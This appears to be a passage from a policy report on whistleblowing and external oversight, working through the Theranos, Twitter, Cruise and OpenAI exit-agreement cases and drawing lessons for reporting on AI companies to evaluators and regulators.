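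Penalties are also missing. An SEC award is a percentage of the money the agency collects, so a whistleblower who reports a false safety claim earns nothing if it leads to no penalty. Berger and Lee measured deterrence among people who knew that exposure could cost their company a great deal under existing laws. An AI company that misleads an evaluator, but not its investors, may face only embarrassment. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a separate programme should pay for reports about AI companies.

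Compensation for retaliation may also fall short. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half in shares or similar awards. The verdict that Murray won and then lost would be worth less than two years of such pay. Courts can probably include lost equity in compensation, but existing statutes do not mention it, and an engineer deciding whether to speak would have to guess what a court might award years later.

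In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, a report that arrived two years late was still useful because courts could return some of the money investors had lost. A settlement could not undo the worst harms that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks, such as help with building biological weapons, so a report about them has to reach someone who can act before the harm happens. Neither section 806 nor Rule 21F-17 requires anyone who receives a report to act on it by a deadline.

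## Theranos: employees tell inspectors what they were not shown

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a California blood-testing company, in 2003, and it began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013. State inspectors examined its laboratory that December and found three faults to correct. Some employees already doubted the laboratory's results by then. Federal inspectors found far more faults in 2015, after a former employee wrote to tell them what the state had missed.

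Theranos claimed that its device, the Edison, could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a finger prick. The company developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve on the Edison, according to Judge Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the appeal judgment that upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of them modified. Visiting investors watched an Edison appear to test their blood while it ran a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on commercial machines. Holmes also put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about the device and told Walgreens that these were independent validations, although the drug companies had not validated it.

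### What a laboratory inspection checks

The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees medical laboratories in the United States. In California, it leaves routine inspections to the state health department, which conducts them about every two years. Inspectors look at staff, procedures and records. They do not certify that a new device works, and the Food and Drug Administration had long chosen not to review tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. The laboratory news site Dark Daily (2022) reported that Tyler Shultz, one of the two Theranos whistleblowers in this section, told a conference that lawmakers should close this "loophole".

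Inspectors therefore depend heavily on two sets of records. The first covers quality control. Each day a laboratory tests samples whose values it already knows, and if a reading falls outside the acceptable range, staff must find out why before reporting patients' results. Laboratories often set the range at two standard deviations either side of the expected value, so a machine that works properly still fails about one check in twenty by chance.

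Cheating is easier in a quality-control check than in proficiency testing, because staff know the right answer in advance. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the laboratory samples with undisclosed contents several times a year and grades the results, usually with a pass mark of 80%. The laboratory must treat these samples exactly as it treats patients' blood. CMS acted to revoke a Tennessee laboratory's certificate after finding, among other faults, that the laboratory had deliberately sent its proficiency-testing samples elsewhere for analysis, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia, DAB CR5400 (2019)*.

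The Edison did not fit this system well, because proficiency programmes generally grade a machine against others of its type, and no other laboratory had an Edison. In such a case the rules let a laboratory check accuracy another way, but it must do the check and keep the records.

In December 2013 Theranos kept its commercial machines in a room that staff called Jurassic Park and its Edisons in another called Normandy. Prosecutors later alleged that Balwani and others had led the state inspector to believe that the laboratory was a single area. Holmes's lawyers replied that there could be legitimate reasons for telling staff where to take an inspector, such as not disrupting work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order re* (2021) that jurors could hear the allegation, without deciding whether it was true. If it was true, nobody needed to forge anything,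 because an inspector who does not know that a second room exists will not ask for its logs.

### Tyler Shultz: a complaint to management and a report to New York

Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, soon after leaving Stanford. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, was on the board. Tyler found that results from the company's Edison device varied widely and that the device failed Theranos's own quality-control standards, according to BioSpace's *The 27-Year Old Who Blew Up Theranos is the Grandson of a Company Director*. In one experiment, the Edison detected 65% to 80% of infections, compared with the 95% that Theranos claimed, according to Whistleblowers International, a law firm's website.

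He also objected to the company's proficiency testing. In early 2014, staff ran some of the samples sent by an outside testing body on both Edisons and commercial machines and got different results. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Balwani replied by email that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees told the newspaper that Theranos then submitted only the commercial machines' results. The outside body was therefore grading machines that Theranos did not use for some patients' tests.

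Shultz raised his concerns with Holmes, who referred him to Daniel Young, a vice president. Young's explanations did not persuade Shultz, who described the problems in an email to Holmes in April 2014. Balwani replied that the accusations rested on "absolute ignorance" and that the only further email he wanted on the subject was an apology. Shultz resigned, and his grandfather sided with Holmes.

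That spring Shultz also wrote, under an alias, to New York State's health department, which ran a proficiency programme that included Theranos. An official confirmed that the practice he described would break state and federal rules, and called it a form of cheating. But the laboratory was in California, the complaint was anonymous, and no inspection is known to have resulted.

### Erika Cheung: a letter to the federal regulator

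Erika Cheung, a recent Berkeley graduate, ran quality-control checks and patients' samples in the Theranos laboratory. She told jurors at Holmes's trial that the Edison often failed its checks and that staff deleted outlying readings to make it pass. Suppose a control sample should read between 80 and 120, and six readings are 98, 102, 105, 110, 160 and 175. Their average is 125, so the machine fails. Without the two highest readings, the average is 104 and the machine passes, even though a third of its readings were far above the range.

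Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, who questioned whether she was qualified to raise them. She resigned in April 2014, within days of Shultz. In September 2015 she wrote to CMS, alleging that the Edison was unreliable, that Theranos cheated on proficiency tests and that it had misled the state inspector in 2013. She later testified that the company "had gone to extreme lengths" to hide what was happening in the laboratory, as Dark Daily reported from Balwani's trial. Weiss reported in *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos's Blood Test Technology* that another former employee had also complained to regulators.

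CMS inspectors arrived unannounced a few days after Cheung wrote. On September 23, evidently at their request, Theranos (2015) supplied a list of the machines then running all its tests and a list of tests it had run on its own devices, with dates. Prosecutors read the company's correspondence with CMS that month as an admission that it was no longer using its own analyser. If so, an inspector who looked only at the day's work would not have seen an Edison testing patients' blood, and the evidence of earlier Edison tests was in old logs.

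### What the inspection found

In October 2014, 29% of quality-control checks on the Edison fell outside Theranos's own acceptable range, according to *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements* (Keown, 2016). If that range was the usual two standard deviations, the failure rate was nearly six times what would be expected by chance.

CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter sent to Theranos in March, explains why the agency rejected the company's response to the findings. Inspectors had found no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, about eight months after the Walgreens launch. Theranos replied that it had run checks before then, but did not explain how it had decided what counted as a pass. It had also loosened its limit on how much repeated measurements of the same sample could vary (the standard deviation divided by the average).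 The protocol it showed inspectors allowed 15%, and the one it submitted afterwards allowed 20%, while the company's own figures ran from 18.7% to 63.8%. According to one log, staff finished testing a batch of bacteriology supplies four days before the batch arrived.

The result on proficiency testing was less clear. CMS found that four of five results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, were unacceptable by the standard of all participating laboratories, and that Theranos had judged them against an inappropriate range of its own. But those results came from a commercial machine and do not show that the company had switched machines to cheat. In its public statement on the inspection, Theranos listed proficiency-test cheating and a hidden laboratory among the press allegations on which inspectors had made no findings. It also called the inspection "scheduled", which the appeal judgment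 contradicts.

The most serious finding was "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, which CMS declared because of failures in haematology, chiefly in a clotting test that ran on commercial equipment rather than the Edison. According to Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*, 81 patients received haematology results without adequate quality control in six months. There was therefore some truth in the press statement that Balwani (2016) circulated to colleagues, that most of the deficiencies were unrelated to the company's own technology. But its further claim that the findings concerned only how staff had used that technology is hard to reconcile with what the company did next.

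The CMS inspector later testified that she had reported problems to Balwani "every day" and was surprised to learn months later that Theranos had not invalidated certain tests (Atkins, 2022, *Balwani Didn't Void Tests After Feds Flagged Issues, Jury Told*). Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director in 2016, voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. Dark Daily reported that this meant issuing corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results. Das testified that Holmes had blamed quality control, but that he thought the instruments had never worked properly.

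On July 7, 2016, CMS imposed sanctions that included revoking the laboratory's certificate and banning Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years, according to The Dark Report (2016). Theranos appealed. Under a settlement in April 2017, CMS withdrew the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years.

The criminal penalties were much heavier, but neither Holmes nor Balwani faced a charge of deceiving the state inspector. Prosecutors used that episode only as evidence of what Holmes knew and intended. Jurors convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients (*USA v. Holmes*, Nguyen, 2025).

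### What the reports gave inspectors

Nobody had to take Cheung's word for anything. Each allegation pointed to records or rooms that inspectors had the power to examine.

| Allegation | What could test it | Outcome in 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reported patients' results from Edisons that had failed quality control | Daily control logs, matched by date to patients' results | CMS found repeated failures; Theranos voided two years of Edison results |
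| Theranos ran proficiency samples on different machines from patients' samples | A dated list of the machine used for each test, beside the proficiency worksheets | Faults in proficiency testing, but no published finding of cheating |
| The 2013 inspector saw only part of the laboratory | A plan of every room that handled patients' blood, and interviews with staff | No published finding; prosecutors raised it later |

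CMS formally called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so the complaint was part of the reason for it. The inspectors' early request for a list of machines and their attention to year-old Edison logs fit Cheung's letter closely. An experienced inspector might have asked for both anyway, but would have had less reason to focus on a device the company had stopped using.

An AI evaluator could likewise use an employee's report to decide what to request, but CMS's authority is harder to copy. CMS could arrive without warning, demand the logs and revoke the laboratory's certificate, whereas an AI company can refuse when METR or Apollo asks for logs.

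### Pressure on the whistleblowers, and their protection

Theranos relied heavily on secrecy agreements. In May 2014 an executive replying to Young (2014) wrote that the team behind a validation study "also needs to sign our trade secret document". Validation shows whether a test is accurate, so the people asked to sign were the ones best placed to report an inaccurate test.

The company increased its pressure on both former employees in 2015, when it suspected them of talking to John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Shultz went to his grandfather's house expecting a private conversation and found two lawyers from Boies Schiller, the company's law firm, waiting with legal papers accusing him of leaking trade secrets. He refused to sign the statement they wanted. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence, and he has said that private investigators followed him.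 A man waiting outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a letter from the same firm threatening to sue. The envelope had a temporary address on it that she thought almost nobody knew.

The law gave them little help against this. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply because Theranos was not a listed company, and the SEC's ban on restrictive agreements covers contact with the SEC, not with a laboratory regulator. California's general whistleblower statute protected reports of lawbreaking to a government agency, and from January 2014 it also covered reports to a manager with authority to act. But it mainly protects workers from punishment by their employer, and Shultz and Cheung had already resigned. They feared a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal immunity for people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence came only in May 2016, and it would not have covered conversations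 with a reporter. Theranos never sued them, but Shultz's family had to pay lawyers in case it did.

### Did the press or the reports bring Theranos down?

Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, about three weeks after the inspection began, so it cannot have caused the inspection. His reporting may have helped, though. He had been speaking to Cheung for months before she wrote to CMS, and Shultz had complained to New York before any reporter was involved, with no visible result.

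The reporting also depended on employees. Carreyrou has said that he could not have broken the story without Shultz, Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, according to an earlier Dark Daily article (2022). Dark Daily reported from Rosendorff's testimony that he had considered a whistleblower lawsuit and had asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's licence. The press probably did more than CMS to destroy the company, because investors and business partners read the newspaper long before they could read an inspection report, and a $30,000 fine would have been too small to ruin a company valued at $9 billion.

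The letter to CMS probably mattered more for the technical findings. A routine inspection was due around December 2015 anyway, two years after the last one, and state inspectors might well have caught the failures in the clotting test, which involved ordinary machines and current records. But they would have had much less reason to ask for the 2014 logs of a device no longer in use. Without those logs, Theranos might never have told tens of thousands of patients and their doctors that their Edison results were void.

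## Twitter and Cruise: security claims and a crash report

At Theranos, inspectors found the failures after a former employee told them where to look. Two later cases went differently. In 2022 Twitter's former head of security told three federal agencies that the company had misled its regulator and its own board, and it is still not publicly settled whether he was right. In 2023 more than a hundred people at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, learned that one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Federal and state regulators met with Cruise that same day but did not learn about the dragging.

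### How Twitter passed its security assessments

Hackers twice gained administrative control of Twitter between January and May 2009. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of misrepresenting its security, and Twitter settled. According to the FTC, the final order of 2011 barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how it protected their non-public information. The order also required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme and have an independent auditor assess the programme every other year for ten years.

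PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Twitter, Inc.'s Information Security Program*, which covers the two years to September 12, 2019, shows how such an assessment worked. Twitter chose a framework, the international standard ISO 27002, and added its own criteria. It then assessed its own risks and designed controls to address them. Its general counsel signed a page asserting that the resulting programme gave "reasonable assurance" that users' information was safe. PwC interviewed staff, watched procedures and inspected evidence, then gave its opinion that the assertion was fair, "based upon the Twitter Information Security Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC added that it was not responsible for how Twitter interpreted the privacy and security laws that applied to it.

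PwC tested Twitter's controls and considered whether they matched the risks, but Twitter had drawn up the lists of both controls and risks. Suppose one control requires managers to review each quarter who has access to live user data. The assessor samples 25 reviews, finds a signature on each and passes the control. If engineers cannot do their jobs without live data, the managers will have approved access for thousands of people, and the data will still be exposed even though the control worked as written.

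At least one serious problem got past the assessments. From about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter targeted advertisements using email addresses and phone numbers that people had supplied for account security. That includes almost all of PwC's two-year period. Twitter itself revealed the practice in October 2019, and PwC signed its favourable opinion on November 11. The government alleged that Twitter had broken the 2011 order, and in May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, according to the FTC's court filing. PwC's tests and results are blacked out in the public copy of its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether PwC examined the practice.

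X Corp., Twitter's successor, disputes the FTC's view. Its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) blames engineering decisions rather than deceit, and cites a January 2026 ruling by a California appeals court that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review that case, but only on the question of who may sue, according to X.

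Ernst & Young assessed the next two years, to September 2021. It certified that Twitter's controls "meet or exceed the protections required", according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* (2022). During that period, in July 2020, a teenager and his accomplices tricked Twitter employees into giving them access and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. Facebook's 2015 and 2017 assessments under a similar order also missed the problems that led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users.

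### What Peiter Zatko alleged

In late 2020, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, recruited Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", to improve security. Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022. That July, his lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid sent a disclosure of nearly 200 pages to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department.

According to a letter from Senator Markey's office to regulators, Zatko alleged that experienced colleagues had told him "unequivocally" that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and was not on track to do so. He alleged that thousands of employees could access live systems and user data, the weakness that led to the FTC's original complaint. He also accused Twitter of knowingly hiring Indian government agents, who could then see that data.

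Some of his allegations concerned what Twitter's board was told. Zatko said that when he tried to tell the board about the security problems, he was told not to. According to his complaint, executives told directors that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed, but not that the software was reporting about a third of the machines as insecure. If so, the 92% figure misled the directors even though it was accurate.

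Twitter was a listed company, so the SEC could act if it had misled investors. The FTC was responsible for the 2011 order, and the Justice Department could sue over violations of it. Congress received a redacted copy, which reached the press in August, and Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13. He compared the FTC's oversight to "letting companies grade their own homework".

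He went to the SEC only after Twitter had fired him, so the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty* probably barred a Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal. His earlier complaints inside Twitter could have supported a claim under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley if they concerned fraud on shareholders. But he had already settled with Twitter in June, for about $7 million according to the *Wall Street Journal*. He could not discuss his complaint publicly, but he could still talk to Congress and the agencies.

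### Twitter's denial and what remains unproven

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and called his account "a false narrative", according to the security association ASIS. It also pointed to the outside audits it had filed with the FTC. Twitter told CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, that Zatko had taken no part in those audits and did not fully understand the company's obligations. Zatko's side replied that his staff were "intimately familiar" with the obligations and had told him Twitter was not complying.

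Twitter had some grounds to doubt Zatko, who arrived nine years after the order and relied on what colleagues told him for his broadest claim. But the audits were poor evidence against him, because he was disputing the account of the programme that Twitter had given its auditors. And if Zatko, as head of security, really had no part in an assessment that covered most of his first year, that is a reason to trust the assessment less.

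No agency is known to have published a finding on whether Twitter was complying in 2021, and later events have not settled the question. The $150 million penalty came before Zatko's disclosure and concerned advertising, not the employee access he complained about. In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of passing user data to Saudi Arabia. The case showed that employees could do real harm with their access, but Abouammo had left the company years before Zatko joined. Ernst & Young resigned as assessor in early 2023. Its replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025, according to X Corp., but by then Elon Musk had bought the company and most of the responsible executives had left.

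The FTC had already tightened the rules in a new order in May 2022, two months before Zatko's disclosure. The FTC must now approve the assessor, the assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, and the company may not misrepresent any material fact to the assessor. This gives a security assessor some of the protection that accountants have under SEC Rule 13b2-2, but the regulator may also pressure the assessor. X's petition quotes David Roque, an Ernst & Young partner, who testified that the FTC seemed to him to be trying to influence the assessment's result before the work began. X chose the quotation and wants the order ended, but a regulator that expects a particular result undermines an audit just as a company does.

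### The crash in San Francisco

The facts of the Cruise crash are much clearer because the car recorded them. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. The Cruise car's laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, so its software classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

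The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. A contractor at the scene had noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in an emergency channel with 77 members that the car had apparently moved with the woman under it. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. During the meeting, an engineer asked Wood in a message whether anyone had raised the movement. Wood replied, "Not yet. I will raise." By about 7 a.m. the senior leadership had also discussed the movement.

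Those leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed Cruise for the crash and left out the Nissan. Before they knew of the dragging, the press team had drafted a line that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The leaders decided that morning not to correct the company's public statement, and staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact.

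Cruise planned to treat regulators differently. Wood would play them the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and his colleagues would answer any questions. The table, drawn from Quinn Emanuel's report, shows what happened.

| Who met or spoke to Cruise on October 3 | What they saw and heard | When Cruise supplied more |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video over a poor connection; Cruise did not mention the dragging | The office asked for nothing further |
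| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | Video cut out before the dragging; Cruise did not mention it | Full video that afternoon; written account on November 3 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, with glitches, while the DMV recalled one that ended at the first stop; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video on October 13 |
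| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered the video | Full video on October 19, with a written answer that still left out the dragging |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Full video, played as many as six times; they asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | They already knew |

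Some of the people giving these briefings had not seen the full video beforehand. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that they learned of the dragging "on the fly" while watching with officials.

NHTSA also required a written report within a day, with details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it. The deputy general counsel was among those meant to approve it. Earlier that day, at a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, she had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", but the report left out the movement. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the woman's condition in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only her condition. The paralegal thought this answered both questions and told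 NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise finally described the movement in its 30-day report, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

The public learned of the dragging sooner, from a *Forbes* article on October 6 rather than from Cruise. Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's board of supervisors, had told the reporter about it. The DMV later wrote that it had learned of the vehicle's movement from another government agency.

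### The penalties, and whether Cruise meant to mislead

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of the omission. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and cut its workforce by 24%. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*.

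In the criminal case that followed in November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. The false record was the one-day report, which left out the dragging. NHTSA had explicitly asked for details from after the crash, so the omission made the report false, even though Cruise sent the agency the full video that same afternoon. An AI company that leaves a similar fact out of a briefing to an evaluator such as METR usually hasn't filed a formal report like this one.

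The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm reasonably argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send NHTSA the video or play it repeatedly to city officials. But it interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) pointed out that its clients included General Motors as well as Cruise and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. However, a company may admit an offence to avoid a trial, and the admission does not show which employees intended what. All that can be said with confidence is that Cruise deliberately kept the dragging from the press and, at best, took very little care to make sure regulators knew.

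### Why so many people stayed silent

The record offers little evidence that fear kept Cruise staff from correcting the company's account. Staff discussed the dragging openly and made sure their superiors knew. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and its report describes no threat against anyone who wanted to correct the account. Fear remains possible, because the firm was not asked to look for retaliation and some contractors refused interviews or did not reply after the layoffs. A lack of legal protection is an even weaker explanation. Federal law already protected employees of vehicle manufacturers who reported safety defects or breaches of reporting rules to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent. It also offered them 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, so a Cruise employee who had corrected the record might have qualified for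 a share of the $1.5 million fine.

There is much better evidence that people believed the regulators already knew. The head of communications wrote that "we did share all the info with all of our regulators". An engineer who had watched Wood prepare the full video had no reason to think otherwise. But this cannot excuse everyone who attended the meetings. After the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Staff marked the question about the movement "[Not discussed]" in their notes. Two interviewees had heard that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved the officials had not noticed, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

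Unclear responsibility is the best-supported explanation. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". Different people attended each meeting, nobody compared notes afterwards, and the chief legal officer said he did not know about the dragging when he attended the DMV briefing. Leaders disbanded the crisis team that evening. Employees suggested a smaller group to keep following the accident, and the chief legal officer liked the idea, but nobody set one up.

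Employees stayed silent partly because Cruise had no process for correcting a company statement. Once the crisis team was gone, an engineer who suspected that NHTSA had missed something had no obvious person to tell, and none of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations would change that. Company lawyers and government affairs staff did not have this excuse, because they dealt with the regulators regularly and could have called them. A hotline to senior management would have added little, because senior management already knew. The company had no one with a duty to correct what it had told outsiders.

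### When a hundred witnesses are no better than ten

Quinn Emanuel's report describes no Cruise employee who contacted a regulator on their own initiative to correct the company's account. That silence would be very surprising if employees had decided independently whether to speak. Suppose that 100 people know a fact, each has a 5% chance of telling the regulator, and auditors contribute nothing. Under the discovery formula from the first section, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

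A shared belief changes the result completely. Let *s* be the chance that everyone thinks the regulator already knows, in which case nobody speaks. Otherwise each of *n* people speaks with probability *r*. The chance of discovery is then

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)

If *s* is 80% and *r* is 25%, each person's average chance of speaking is still 5%, but the chance of discovery falls from 99.4% to 20%. With only ten people it would be 19%, so the other ninety add about one percentage point. The chance of discovery cannot exceed 1 − *s*, however many people know. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company cannot assume that a false statement would be reported just because many of its staff would have noticed it.

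Extra witnesses can even make discovery less likely. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a report to the regulator is worth *b* to each of the *n* people who know, but whoever speaks suffers a personal loss *c*, smaller than *b*. Each would rather somebody else did it. If all of them behave alike and none can do better by changing course, the chance that nobody speaks is (*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)). When *c* is half of *b*, the chance of a report is 75% with two witnesses, 54% with ten and 50% with a hundred. As the group grows, each person is less likely to speak, and this slightly outweighs the larger number who could.

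Making one person at Cruise responsible for telling NHTSA, and for confirming to everyone else what NHTSA had been able to see, would therefore have done more than encouraging each employee to be braver. One message in the emergency channel saying that the video had cut out might have ended the belief that the regulator knew what had happened. The lawyer who noticed the problem wrote about it that morning, but only to one colleague.

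## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Cruise's staff stayed silent without a contract requiring it, but until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, routinely signed agreements never to criticise the company. They signed because refusing could cost them equity worth millions of dollars. They also promised to keep the terms secret, so outsiders could see that few former employees criticised OpenAI but had no way to know that many had promised not to.

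### How the agreements worked

Technology workers often receive part of their pay as equity that vests over time, and they normally keep vested equity when they leave. At OpenAI, departing employees with vested equity were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it, according to a separation letter published by Vox and quoted in Hasnain's reading log. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called such a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

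In an ordinary release of claims, a departing worker gives up the right to sue. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces clauses from OpenAI's release that also restricted what signers could say. Signers agreed not to make disparaging statements about the company to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for any damages if they broke either promise. The non-disparagement clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so on a strict reading even a true criticism could violate it.

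OpenAI also gave people little time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. OpenAI extended the deadline for people who pushed back, but most signed. After one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat from canceling his equity to stopping him from selling it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes the Vox article.

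The second threat was easier to carry out. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees mostly sell them in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company arranges with investors. Equity that its owner keeps but can never sell is worth little. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, OpenAI had let former employees sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell up to $10 million.

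### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than people. The exit papers put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces his statement that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and would not sign the papers.

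Because he had not signed, he could talk about the terms. In mid-May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed them in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he had not known about. Piper then published documents that made it hard to believe he had not known. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. The signatures do not prove that Altman lied, since executives do sign papers they have not read closely. But OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI fallout* (2024), points out that its chief operating officer was still signing documents with the same terms on April 29.

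Within days of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Altman said in defence that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. That may well be true, but the threat could silence former employees without being carried out. The SEC took a similar view when it fined KBR over wording that could deter witnesses.

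### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Four were still at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

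1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the same bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
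4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The second commitment would have helped the hypothetical engineer who knows about the unmonitored model. The "independent organization with relevant expertise" could be an evaluator such as METR. None of the US laws described so far clearly names such an evaluator as a recipient of protected reports.

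The signatories argued that whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They were largely right about the law at the time, since a company that shortens its safety tests may break no law. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, used OpenAI's safety framework as an example. He thought it was well drafted, but said that a team given too little time to carry it out might have nobody to tell except the company, and that the public would have no good way to find out.

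Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, argued that safety rules would help even where regulators struggled to enforce them. People have a right to report crimes, but being unsafe is often not a crime. With safety rules in place, employees could lawfully report companies that broke them.

### Few specifics, and real secrets

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the whistleblowers for warning of grave risks without giving many details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in that day's *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the accusations lacked detail.

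Microsoft soon withdrew its denial and confirmed that it had tested an early version of the Bing chatbot in India without approval from the safety board meant to review such releases. This is a clear case of a former employee correcting a company statement, though it does not show that the group's broader warnings were right. It also shows the value of a specific allegation, which Microsoft could check, unlike a claim that OpenAI was reckless.

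Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but objected that the fourth commitment would let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they saw fit, which could itself be dangerous. AI companies do hold secrets that could cause harm, such as model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Achiam also feared that the commitment would damage trust inside the companies. He wrote that their leaders had let staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk for years on the understanding that nobody shared secrets. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they expected the researchers to publish what they heard.

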